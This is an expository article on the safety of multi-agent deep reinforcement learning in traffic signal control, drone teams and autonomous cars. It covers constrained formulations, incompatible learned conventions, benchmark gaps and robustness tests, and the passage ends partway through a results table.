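# Safety of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning in traffic control, drones and autonomous cars

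## Several learning agents and the meanings of safety

Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each agent is a decision-maker, such as a car, drone or traffic signal, that uses a neural network to choose its actions. Researchers have proposed MARL for coordinating traffic lights across a city, for drone teams and for autonomous cars, because the right action for each machine depends on what the machines around it are doing. Poor coordination in these settings can injure people. It is not obvious what it means for such a team to be safe, partly because "safe" has several precise meanings that are easy to confuse, and partly because a team can be unsafe even when each member is safe on its own.

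### Learning by trial and error

The simplest case has a single agent. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a numerical score for what just happened. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The agent learns by trying actions, without being told which are right. Training changes the policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

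Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, for example, trained simulated cars to drive in cities using no recordings of human drivers from those cities. Each car observes its own speed and goal, and the vehicles and road edges within a limited range. Its action, taken ten times a second, is a small shift in position and heading. Its reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. They kept the reward simple to show that their results did not come from tuning it carefully.

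A reward of this kind trades collisions off against arrivals. Suppose each arrival adds 1 to the reward and each collision subtracts 0.75. A policy that reaches the goal on 90 trips out of 100 and never collides averages 0.90 per trip. A policy that reaches it on 98 trips and collides on the other two averages 0.98 − 0.015 = 0.965, so training on reward alone favours the policy that crashes. A penalty above 4 would reverse the order in this example, but for any finite penalty, a large enough gain in arrivals can outweigh some number of crashes.

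Since rewards often arrive late, training does not maximise the reward of the next step. It maximises the expected return,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

In a very small environment, the policy could be a table with one row for each observation. A table doesn't work for a car, which almost never sees exactly the same scene twice. Earlier systems dealt with this by using features that people designed by hand. Deep neural networks learn compact representations of complicated inputs themselves, and *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) credits this ability with the spread of reinforcement learning to much harder problems. The network takes in the observation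 as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts its internal weights. A safety problem is that the network produces an action even for inputs unlike anything in its training, and its output doesn't show which actions are based on experience and which are extrapolation.

### Several agents at once

With more than one agent, the environment responds to the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions at one moment. The number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten cars with five possible actions each have 5^10, or nearly ten million, at every step.

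Each agent also sees only part of the scene. A parked van may hide a cyclist from one car but not from another, so a good policy has to use the history of what the agent has observed and done, not just its latest observation. In the worst case, finding the best policy for a single agent that sees everything takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, while for a team whose members have partial views it takes, in effect, doubly exponential time (Amato, 2024, *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*). Practical methods therefore look for good policies rather than the best one.

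The other agents are learning too. Suppose a car has learned to pull into a certain gap because the car behind always brakes early. If the car behind learns to brake later as training continues, the same manoeuvre ends in a crash, although the road and the first car have not changed. Wong and colleagues describe this as a moving target, because the best policy for each agent shifts whenever the other policies shift. Most single-agent methods assume that the rules of the environment stay fixed, which is not true here.

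How closely the agents' goals align also matters. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) distinguishes cooperative, adversarial and mixed settings. Road traffic is mixed because drivers have different destinations and compete for the same space, but none of them wants a collision. Most research on safe MARL nevertheless studies the cooperative case, where all agents share one reward, because it is easier to handle.

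Teams are usually trained by centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, ranks as the dominant model of coordination in current research and applications. In a common version, each agent $i$ has a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, the probability of action $a_i$ given its own history $h_i$. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how good a joint action is, and it may take as input the histories and actions of all agents. Engineers use these estimates to train every policy, then discard the critic once training ends. For this reason, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls it perfectly valid for critics to use information that no agent will have later, provided the policies do not rely on it. Amato remarks that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined centralised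 training with decentralised execution, and he applies the term to any method that uses information in training that is missing during execution.

The component that took in every agent's information is gone on the road, so any coordination must already be in the separate policies. This works well among agents that learned together, but agents on public roads are not guaranteed to meet only their training partners. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) observe in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that research on cooperative MARL typically assumes that agents will keep working with the partners they trained with.

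### A separate account for harm

To stop arrivals from paying for crashes, researchers count harm in a number of its own, the cost, and set a limit on it. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, put this into a model called a constrained Markov game. They allow each agent several costs. With one cost per agent, the game consists of:

- $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, the agents;
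- $S$, the set of states, where a state $s$ describes the whole world at one moment, such as the position and speed of every car;
- $A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$, the set of joint actions, where $A_i$ holds the actions open to agent $i$, and a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ picks one for each agent;
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition probabilities: how likely state $s'$ is to follow when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$;
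- $\rho$, the probabilities of the possible starting states;
- $R(s, a)$, the reward that the team shares;
- $C_i(s, a)$, the cost to agent $i$, for instance 1 if it collides at this step and 0 if it does not;
- $d_i$, the limit on agent $i$'s cost;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1.

The policies of all agents together form the joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$. The aim is to find the joint policy that achieves

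$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_i(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d_i \ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the joint action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all possible trips when the starting state is drawn from $\rho$, the agents follow $\pi$, and the state changes according to $P$. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible on average while keeping each agent's average total cost below its limit. A joint policy that breaks a limit is ruled out, however many goals it reaches. Several algorithms search for joint policies that stay within such limits.

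Definitions differ in what an agent's cost depends on. Gu and colleagues let it depend only on the state and that agent's own action. They reason that an action's immediate effect is local and that it harms others later, through the states that follow. Their example is a car that runs a red light and causes trouble in the traffic moments afterwards. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, let the cost depend on the joint action, as the formula above does. That is the more natural choice at a junction, where a collision between two cars depends on what both of them do.

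In both versions, the average in agent $i$'s constraint is taken over the joint policy $\pi$, not over $\pi_i$ alone. An agent can therefore exceed its limit when another agent's policy changes, even if its own policy stays the same.

The discount factor makes sense for rewards, but in the constraint it also gives less weight to future harm. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions per second, a collision ten seconds from now counts as about 0.37 of a collision now. A discounted limit of 0.01 collisions can therefore permit more than one collision in a hundred trips.

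### Three meanings of "safe"

The constraint above applies to averages, which is only one meaning of safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, compares seven formulations from the literature on single agents. Three differences among them matter most for a team of agents on the road.

Harm below a limit on average is the constraint of the game as defined above: $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\sum_t \gamma^t C_i(s_t, a_t)] \le d_i$.

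Harm with low probability is a limit on the chance that anything bad happens at all during a trip:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(s_t \text{ is unsafe at some step } t\big) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small number such as one in a million.

The strictest meaning of safety is that no harm occurs at any step, that is, $\Pr_{\pi}\big(C_i(s_t, a_t) = 0\big) = 1$ for every agent $i$ and every step $t$. Some versions instead allow $C_i$ to reach a small limit at each step.

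A hypothetical example shows how these definitions of safety can lead to different conclusions. Suppose harm is measured by the number of damaged cars, without discounting. In team A, one trip in 100 ends with a single car scraping a barrier. In team B, one trip in 1,000 ends in a ten-car pile-up. Both teams average 0.01 damaged cars per trip, so a limit on the average either accepts both or rejects both. A limit of 0.5 per cent on the probability of any damage during a trip accepts team B, despite its pile-ups, and rejects team A. Requiring no harm at any step rejects both.

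The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a team that keeps the expected number below $\delta$ also keeps the probability below $\delta$. A low probability doesn't guarantee a low expected number, because a single bad trip may contain many unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues prove the bound for undiscounted costs. The argument doesn't hold for discounted costs, because harm late in a trip adds very little to the sum.

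The appropriate meaning of safety depends on the hazard. Kushwaha and colleagues give a minimum distance between cars, and an altitude corridor for drones, as conditions that must hold at every step, while for an autonomous landing it is common to accept a crash probability below some small $\delta$. Stricter requirements usually reduce performance. For example, a team of cars that must never come near a collision will often drive more slowly. Strict safety is also hard to achieve through learning alone, so engineers often add a safety filter, which changes a policy's proposed action when that action would be unsafe. Even a guarantee "with probability 1" applies only to the model, meaning the transition probabilities $P$ and the joint policy $\pi$ used in the calculation. If pedestrians or other cars do something to which $P$ assigns zero probability, the guarantee does not cover it.

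Any of these limits can apply only to the finished policies or throughout training as well. Safety during training is harder to achieve because every half-trained policy must also respect the limits. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, it typically requires extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe policy to start from. In Wachi and colleagues' catalogue, most methods for average limits guarantee safety only after learning has converged, if at all, whereas most methods for every-step limits also guarantee it during training.

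In a simulator a crash hurts nobody, and early crashes can even be useful. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained ten agents to drive around a small grid, with a reward of −5 for hitting another agent. They had to phase that penalty in over the first 400,000 of 800,000 training episodes, so that the agents learned to drive first and to avoid crashes later, because otherwise they got stuck in a policy of never moving. No one could follow that schedule with real cars. Training in simulation avoids harm during learning, but it leaves open whether the finished policies are safe in use, because they have been shown to be safe only in the simulator, among simulated drivers.

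### Two training runs at one junction

Two cars, one heading north and the other east, reach a junction without lights at the same moment. Each can see the other clearly. One of them has to go first, but it makes no difference which.

An engineer trains the pair twice, from different random starting weights. In run 1, training settles on "northbound first", where the northbound car drives straight through and the eastbound car waits for it to clear the junction. In run 2, it settles on "eastbound first", with the roles reversed. In testing, each pair of policies then crosses thousands of times without a collision. Both pairs have a cost of zero and meet the strictest of the limits, no harm at any step.

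Now mix them, as happens when cars from two manufacturers meet, or two versions of one manufacturer's software.

| | Eastbound from run 1 (waits) | Eastbound from run 2 (goes) |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound from run 1 (goes) | both cross safely | collision |
| Northbound from run 2 (waits) | deadlock | both cross safely |

When the northbound car from run 1 meets the eastbound car from run 2, both drive on and collide. In the opposite pairing, each car waits for the other to clear the junction, so neither ever moves. This is called a deadlock. A cost that counts only collisions is zero in a deadlock, so the junction would satisfy a safety constraint based on that cost even though traffic has stopped permanently.

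Neither policy has malfunctioned. Better sensors would not help, since both cars already see the whole scene and nothing in it shows which run the other car came from. The northbound car may brake when it notices that the other is not yielding, if its training gave it a reason to. But in run 1 the eastbound car always yielded after the first clumsy stages, so the northbound car got little practice with one that does not. Gu and colleagues mention a different case, in which two cars enter an unprotected junction unaware of each other. Here each car sees the other, but they follow different rules about what to do.

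Safety is therefore a property of the combination of policies, so the northbound policy from run 1 can't be called safe or unsafe on its own. Its expected number of collisions per crossing is 0 with one partner and 1 with another.

A convention is a shared way of resolving a conflict that works only if everyone follows it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of driving on the right, which lets cars avoid each other without knowing where anyone is going. To find the conventions in a collection of trained policies, the paper computes a cross-play matrix, which records the expected return of every policy with every possible partner. The table above is a small cross-play matrix that shows outcomes instead of returns. Ordinary testing fills in only the diagonal, where policies meet the partners they trained with, but at this junction all the dangerous outcomes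 occur between policies that didn't train together.

Lerer and Peysakhovich treat each convention as an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. They call two conventions incompatible if the agents are not in equilibrium when one follows the first convention and the rest follow the second. The conventions at the junction meet this definition, because either car would have done better to wait in the collision and would do better to go in the deadlock.

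They also found such a split in learned policies. Of 20 training runs of their grid traffic game, some produced agents that drive on the left and others produced agents that drive on the right. An agent from one group earned less reward when they placed it among nine agents from the other. They report only reward, which combines crashes with slow progress, so the result shows that the two conventions are incompatible but doesn't measure how dangerous the mismatch is. The agent learned to drive on the same side as the group it was about to join when training also rewarded agreement with just 20 recorded actions from that group, two from each of its ten members.

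When recordings of the future partners are not available, an alternative is to train a policy against a varied population of partners, so that it learns to recognise a convention and adapt to it. Sriraman and colleagues point out that, in the usual form of this method, a policy trained only with partners that have fixed habits becomes a follower, with no experience of a partner that also adapts. At the junction, two such followers could easily wait for each other.

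In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, all the cars were copies of one policy, a method known as self-play, and the training penalised departures from an earlier policy that imitated human drivers. Separate training runs that use the same imitation policy might learn the same human driving conventions, though this is a conjecture that the experiments do not establish. Two companies whose cars learned from different imitation policies, or from none, could not count on sharing conventions, and tests of each company's cars only with each other would not reveal a clash between the two companies' cars.

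## Why dangerous situations were rarely studied

For most of MARL's history, few researchers tested how teams of agents behave in dangerous situations, including encounters with agents they weren't trained with, though researchers knew this mattered. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) called provable safety guarantees difficult but necessary for autonomous driving and robotics in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field's theory.

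Four years later, Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in a broader survey also called *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, still found "relatively little research" on safety. Their survey describes applications in nine domains and cites more than 250 works, but it reviews just five papers on methods for safe MARL. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, also found few works that examine safety in MARL explicitly, though they saw the number rising. Kushwaha and colleagues, in a survey last updated in April 2026, call safe MARL a young research area. Three of the five open problems they list concern multiple agents: keeping agents safe when each sees only its surroundings, when their goals compete, and when the environment or the set of agents changes. The other two, training without any safety violations and acting safely on incomplete information, also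 arise with a single agent.

These are expert judgements, and the nearest thing to a count comes from a study of how carefully researchers evaluate their algorithms. For *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) collected 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. None of the 75 titles contains the word "safe", "safety", "risk", "collision" or "constraint". Titles are a crude measure, since a paper can cover collisions without mentioning them in its title. The list is also incomplete, as it omits *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), which appeared at one of the conferences that Gorsane and colleagues searched. Still, if safety had been a major topic, at least a few of the titles would probably have mentioned it.

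### Benchmarks where nothing gets damaged

Gorsane and colleagues also recorded which environments researchers tested their algorithms in. Of the 75 papers, 37 used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one unit in a battle from the video game StarCraft II. Another environment, in which simple simulated particles chase each other or spread out over landmarks, appeared in 33. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from the rest of 2022, and the same two environments still dominated.

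The usual score on SMAC is the share of battles won. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reward as 10 for a kill and 200 for a win. A squad that wins with one survivor gets the same 200 for winning as a squad that loses nobody. That is reasonable in StarCraft, where sacrificing a unit is often good tactics, but it would be a bad way to score a team of delivery drones.

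Researchers also reported results in ways that made rare failures hard to see. Gorsane and colleagues found that a third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty and many relied on only a few training runs. If one run in twenty produces a dangerous policy, five runs will miss it about 77 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues point out that very inconsistent methods are unusable where safety is a priority. They also report that SMAC's developers found its original version so predictable that agents can solve it by memorising what to do at each time step. A high score on that version is therefore weak evidence that a team of agents can cope with unexpected events.

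The dominance of games is well documented. It may have caused the neglect of safety, but this is an inference. It is plausible because researchers compare new algorithms with published scores, and these scores contained no measure of harm. Alternatives now exist. Kushwaha and colleagues list six environments for safe reinforcement learning, two of which support several agents, and mention three more suites of multi-robot tasks with safety constraints. However, games are still used. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates its new method on SMAC and simulated football, which it describes as widely used benchmarks.

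Papers about applications might have filled the gap, since drones can collide with things, but the people who applied MARL to drones seem to have published in different places from the people who developed the algorithms. In *Mixed Human-UAV Reinforcement Learning*, a short review presented in 2022, Brandizzi, Brunori and colleagues searched major machine-learning and multi-agent conferences, including NeurIPS and AAMAS, for work on teams of drones and found nothing relevant. In engineering databases they found a fast-growing literature, which they sorted into area coverage, trajectory generation, communication, and taking over computing tasks from other devices.

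Such tasks have their own measures of success, just as traffic-signal studies usually measure travel time. A coverage score, for example, rises with the area that the drones observe, but it doesn't fall when two drones nearly collide unless someone adds a penalty for near misses. Application papers' focus on task performance is documented for traffic, but for drones it is an inference from the kinds of task in the review.

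Many researchers who did consider collisions handled them only by reducing the reward or ending the episode when one occurred. Garg and colleagues report that these approaches are more popular than methods that treat safety explicitly, although they do not guarantee safety. In small experiments they can look sufficient. Several studies of robot navigation reported no violations with few agents, but violations exceeded 3 per cent with eight agents in one study and with twenty in another. A researcher who stopped at four robots could therefore have honestly concluded that the problem was solved. Very large penalties make the reward vary so much that training works less well, so raising the penalty is not an easy solution.

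### Rules for a team are hard to divide

Garg and colleagues offer one explanation for the neglect, which is that finding a policy that respects safety constraints is already difficult for a single agent and harder for a team. It is harder partly because many safety rules apply to the team as a whole. A drone can check its own altitude, but it cannot tell from its own position whether the team's radio network is still connected, because that depends on where all the drones are. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a team's safety cost is the sum of individual costs only when each unsafe event depends on a single agent, which is not true of collisions between agents.

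A safety rule can be easier to write than to train a team to follow, because a violation doesn't show which robot should change its behaviour. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three warehouse robots carrying one large load past an obstacle that the load must never touch. If it does touch, the best correction may be for one robot to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. Training that penalises all three equally also discourages the two that were acting correctly, and in the paper's illustration the team ends up in a deadlock.

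Their remedy starts by turning the rule into a number. Suppose the clearance between load and obstacle over four time steps is 0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.6 metres, where a negative number means overlap. The cost of the episode is its worst overlap, 0.6. Training charges this cost at the moments when the overlap reaches a new maximum: 0.3 at the second step, nothing at the third and another 0.3 at the fourth. It then divides each charge among the robots in proportion to their influence:

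$$w_{i,t} = \frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_{j} z_{j,t}}.$$

Here $w_{i,t}$ is robot $i$'s share of the charge at step $t$. The number $z_{i,t}$ measures the robot's influence, which is how strongly a small change in its action at step $t$ would alter the violation over the whole episode. If the three robots' influences are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the first receives 80 per cent of the charge.

In simulated transport tasks, this method completed the job safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as other constrained methods. It has two limitations that matter on the road. First, $z_{i,t}$ measures the size of a robot's influence but not its direction, so a robot that was steering the load away from the obstacle can also receive a large share of the blame. Second, the calculation needs a differentiable model of the world. Engineers can write one for a load on wheels, but nobody has an accurate one for a junction full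 of human drivers.

### Danger is rare in data and expensive in reality

Reinforcement learning needs many examples, and ordinary driving supplies few dangerous ones. In *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe data in which routine segments far outnumber critical ones. If, for example, one segment in 10,000 were dangerous and each training update drew 250 segments at random, only about one update in 40 would include a dangerous segment. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore draw risky segments more often. They also observe that most research on dangerous driving concerns a single autonomous car, and that too little work covers several vehicles.

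Collecting experience with real machines instead is expensive, because robots and cars may break while they explore, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues warn. Training can also take many attempts. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train simulated agents for 20 million steps in episodes of at most 200 steps, which makes at least 100,000 episodes. If one episode in a thousand destroyed a real drone, the same training would destroy at least a hundred drones.

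Both difficulties are documented, but their effect on what researchers chose to study is again inferred. The risk of breaking hardware is a reason to study safety more, but it also pushes the work into simulators, which contain only the dangers that their makers thought to include. For instance, a simulated team will not experience a radio failure in heavy rain unless someone has programmed the rain and its effect on the radio.

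### How far the gap has closed

Safe MARL now gets more attention than it once did. In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues published a method that blocks unsafe joint actions, and Gu and colleagues released algorithms for training agents under safety constraints. By 2026, leading artificial intelligence conferences included work on safety.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues say in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Safety Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (AAAI 2026) that limits on average cost fail to ensure safety throughout a task. They instead use conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. In the earlier example, teams A and B have the same average damage, but this measure separates them. Over the worst thousandth of trips, team A, with its single-car scrapes, averages one damaged car, and team B, with its rarer pile-ups, averages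 ten. In simulated benchmarks, their algorithm earned more reward than earlier methods, with fewer violations.

Deng and colleagues promise "zero-violation" safety in an extended abstract at AAMAS 2026. They first train a team of agents for its task alone, then train a second network to correct the team's actions using a control barrier function (CBF), which measures the safety margin and limits how fast it may shrink. In their test, agents spread out to cover landmarks, and a violation occurs when two agents come too close or one leaves the permitted area. The comparison includes MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, two algorithms from Gu and colleagues, and MAPPO, a standard method with no safety constraint.

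| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |

This is a good compromise between safety and performance, but the rate is still 3.3 per cent. The theory guarantees safety if the barrier condition always holds, but the correcting network learns to satisfy it only approximately. It is also unclear what the rate measures. The paper defines it as one minus the share of landmarks covered, yet the two columns do not add up to 100 per cent in any row. Even a rate of zero would apply only to simulated agents on a small plane.

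Much of the recent progress has been in avoiding collisions in simulation when the rules of motion are known in advance, a problem that is now well studied. Garg and colleagues describe learned barrier functions that engineers trained with a few tens of agents and then used in simulations with thousands. These functions are hard to verify, and the agents can end up in deadlock. In the same survey's comparison, only the methods that put a safety filter around the policy have guarantees that hold up in practice, and these methods need a known model of how the agents move.

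Traffic that mixes machines and people does not fit that description well. Zhou, Liu and Tang list the protection of humans among the things existing methods leave out, and Brandizzi and colleagues found only one paper on mixed teams of people and several drones. The gap has narrowed a little since then. For example, Wang, Chen and colleagues include pedestrians and other vehicles in their model of dangerous traffic, and report up to 92 per cent fewer collisions in simulation. But simulated pedestrians can only behave in ways the simulator's rules allow. Kushwaha and colleagues still consider it a largely open question how cars that each pursue their own objective, such as cars from different manufacturers, can learn to avoid one another.

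Partial failure has been studied more than a search for the word "safety" would suggest, because much of this work is called robustness research. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) is one example. Zhou, Liu and Tang describe an experiment in which an attacker manipulated what a single agent observed, and the whole team's reward and win rate fell. However, this research has often used the same games. Zhou, Liu and Tang also describe a framework for testing robustness whose experiments used SMAC, as did the 2026 work on interaction-breaking attacks. Such experiments are useful for showing how one faulty teammate can lose a battle, but they provide little evidence about how a faulty car endangers the people around it.

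Unreliable communication remains a practical problem even for methods with good theory. A filter that relies on a neighbour's position can approve an unsafe action if that position arrives late, and Garg and colleagues list communication delays and errors among the open challenges. Combinations of faults are harder still. A method that can separately handle a lost link between cars, a pedestrian stepping out and a failing sensor in the car behind may not handle all three at once. None of the experiments above tests such a combination. Kushwaha and colleagues come closest to discussing this in their open problem about changing conditions, where they say that safe learning has seen little study.

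In 2023, Garg and colleagues reported that engineers had not yet applied existing techniques for verifying neural networks to multi-agent systems, because the calculations grow too quickly with the size of the problem. Later results from Deng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues improve the behaviour of simulated teams, but do not show that a guarantee would still hold for hundreds of real vehicles with worn brakes, delayed messages and imperfect sensors.

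## City traffic: learned signals and learned vehicles at junctions

In the earlier example, the two cars were in danger at the junction because of a convention that neither could see. A traffic light solves this by showing the convention to everyone, including drivers who have never met. This makes signal control one of the safer uses of MARL. An agent that only decides which lights turn green can manage traffic badly without directing two streams of cars into each other. Some researchers want to remove the lights and let learned vehicles settle who goes first, which brings back the danger of hidden conventions.

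### One agent per junction

In the usual design, each junction with signals is an agent. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, simulated nine such junctions in a 3×3 grid with spacing taken from central Athens. Each agent chooses a phase, a set of movements that get a green light together, once per simulated second.

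The agent bases this choice on 79 numbers. Of these, 64 describe traffic on the junction's own approaches, including the distance and speed of the two nearest vehicles in each stream and the share of vehicles standing still. The other 15 give the current signal phase at the junction and its four neighbours, how long each phase has lasted, and whether the lights are changing.

The reward for junction $i$ is

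$$r_i = \kappa_s s_i - \kappa_q q_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the mean speed on the incoming roads, $q_i$ is the length of the queues there, and the weights $\kappa_s$ and $\kappa_q$ set how much each counts. All nine agents share one policy, and training maximises the sum of their rewards, so it doesn't pay to push a queue onto a neighbour.

This reward does not account for collisions. That omission would be reckless for a policy that steers cars, but it is reasonable for signals because the designers deal with collisions elsewhere.

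### Safety rules outside the learning

The agent chooses among eight phases, none of which gives green to conflicting movements. When the phase changes, the simulator inserts a fixed five-second clearance interval, yellow and then red, so that vehicles already in the junction can leave before cross traffic starts. The agent cannot shorten or skip this interval.

Real signal controllers have further rules. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, reproduced several of them at a single simulated junction, including minimum green times and restrictions on which phases may follow which. Some actions are therefore illegal at any given moment, and the program masks them. The policy network gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$, and the probability of choosing it is

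$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Masking gives every illegal action a large negative score before this calculation, which makes its probability practically zero. It is much like a safety filter, but it works before the agent chooses instead of correcting the choice afterwards.

These rules do not depend on training. Even a network with random weights, which would cause severe traffic jams, could not show green to two crossing streams. For this one hazard, the signals are safe at every step, the strictest of the three meanings of safety. The rules don't stop a driver from running a red light, and they stop working when the signals lose power, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

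They also depend on engineers choosing suitable values. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026) cuts the clearance interval to two seconds so that the signals can respond faster. Some roads in its simulation have a speed limit of 20 metres per second. If a car at that speed is 50 metres from the stop line when the light turns yellow, and the driver takes one second to react, stopping in time requires braking at 6.7 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. If the driver carries on, the car reaches the line after 2.5 seconds, half a second after cross traffic may have got its green. With a five-second interval, the same car would reach the line with 2.5 seconds left to cross. The study reports only queues and speeds, so its results would not show such a conflict.

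### Failures that the rules leave open

Most of the remaining failures begin as congestion. If the road beyond a junction is full, cars that enter on green stop in the middle and block the cross traffic, which then backs up into the next junction. Engineers call this spillback. When the blocked junctions form a loop, the streets become deadlocked. In the Athens-based grid, an agent observes its neighbours' signals but not their queues, so it cannot directly observe whether the road ahead is full. Agents in the 2026 study do observe how many vehicles are approaching the neighbouring junctions.

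A learned signal can also keep drivers on a quiet street waiting too long. If the reward counts only total delay, holding one driver so that twenty others can pass increases the reward, and this can remain true for a long time. Kwesiga and colleagues saw a mild form of this in one test, where two left turns used by just 60 vehicles an hour had slightly longer delays than under conventional control, although most other movements improved. Pei and colleagues added a waiting-time penalty to the reward for their artificial grid, partly to prevent such long waits. They dropped it for a network based on Monaco because it made the reward too erratic for stable training.

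Faulty detectors are harder to deal with, because the agent cannot tell a queue that the detector misses from an empty road. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) simulated detectors that overlook some vehicles. As the share of overlooked vehicles rose, a controller that relied on detected queues performed markedly worse. A controller that also used data from connected vehicles, which report their own movements, was much less sensitive. Missing more vehicles on each affected lane did more harm than having more lanes affected. A second source of data therefore helps if the same fault does not disable both.

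*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) lists sensor failures, road incidents and changes in demand as conditions that a robust system must withstand. It describes earlier work by Rodrigues and Azevedo, who made a learned signal at a single junction more resilient to failed sensors, partly by using historical traffic patterns. Two other groups tested demand thoroughly but left other conditions to future research: sensor failures for Kwesiga and colleagues, and degraded sensors, accidents and unannounced road closures for Pei and colleagues.

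### Demand unlike the training data

Kwesiga and colleagues trained one policy on a single traffic pattern and another on three patterns. They compared both with actuated control, the current standard in the field, which extends or ends each green according to simple rules and detector readings. On the pattern both had trained on, each policy cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement. On a very different pattern, the first policy did worse than actuated control for eastbound traffic, while the second still did better for most movements. The researchers had tuned the actuated signals for this new pattern, which made them harder to beat. However, the new pattern was also more familiar to the second policy, because one of its three training patterns was closer to it than the first policy's only pattern was.

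For a whole network, it is not obvious in advance which traffic patterns will cause trouble. Pei and colleagues handed the search to a second neural network, which acts as an opponent. They began with signals trained only on evenly spread traffic. They then defined eight demand patterns, one from drone recordings of Athens and seven artificial, such as heavy flows into the centre or along one axis. Every ten minutes, the opponent observes the speed and density at each junction and chooses weights $w_k$ that mix the patterns into the next ten minutes of traffic:

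$$\lambda_{\text{mix}} = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k \lambda^{(k)}, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k = 1.$$

Here $\lambda^{(k)}$ lists the vehicle flows in pattern $k$. The opponent's reward is the total time vehicles spend waiting, so it learns to find mixtures that the signals handle badly. The researchers then froze the opponent and continued training the signals against it.

The longest average queue on any pattern fell from 105 vehicles to 51, and the lowest average speed rose from 4.7 to 6.5 m/s. On a ninth pattern, which neither version was trained on, queues fell by 42 per cent. The original signals were trained on artificial traffic. Their longest queue, by a wide margin, was on the one pattern taken from real traffic, the Athens recordings, even though the paper describes that pattern as relatively balanced.

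The original signals in this experiment had been trained on only one pattern, so ordinary training on all eight might have helped as much as training against the opponent. The 2026 study avoids this problem by training the original signals on all 11 of its patterns. It also lets the opponent keep learning as the signals improve, and it covers larger networks, with a grid of 25 junctions and 30 irregular junctions from Monaco. The table gives the average number of queued vehicles on each algorithm's worst pattern, before and after the extra training.

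| Algorithm | Grid, before | Grid, after | Monaco, before | Monaco, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C | 220 | 180 | 203 | 55 |
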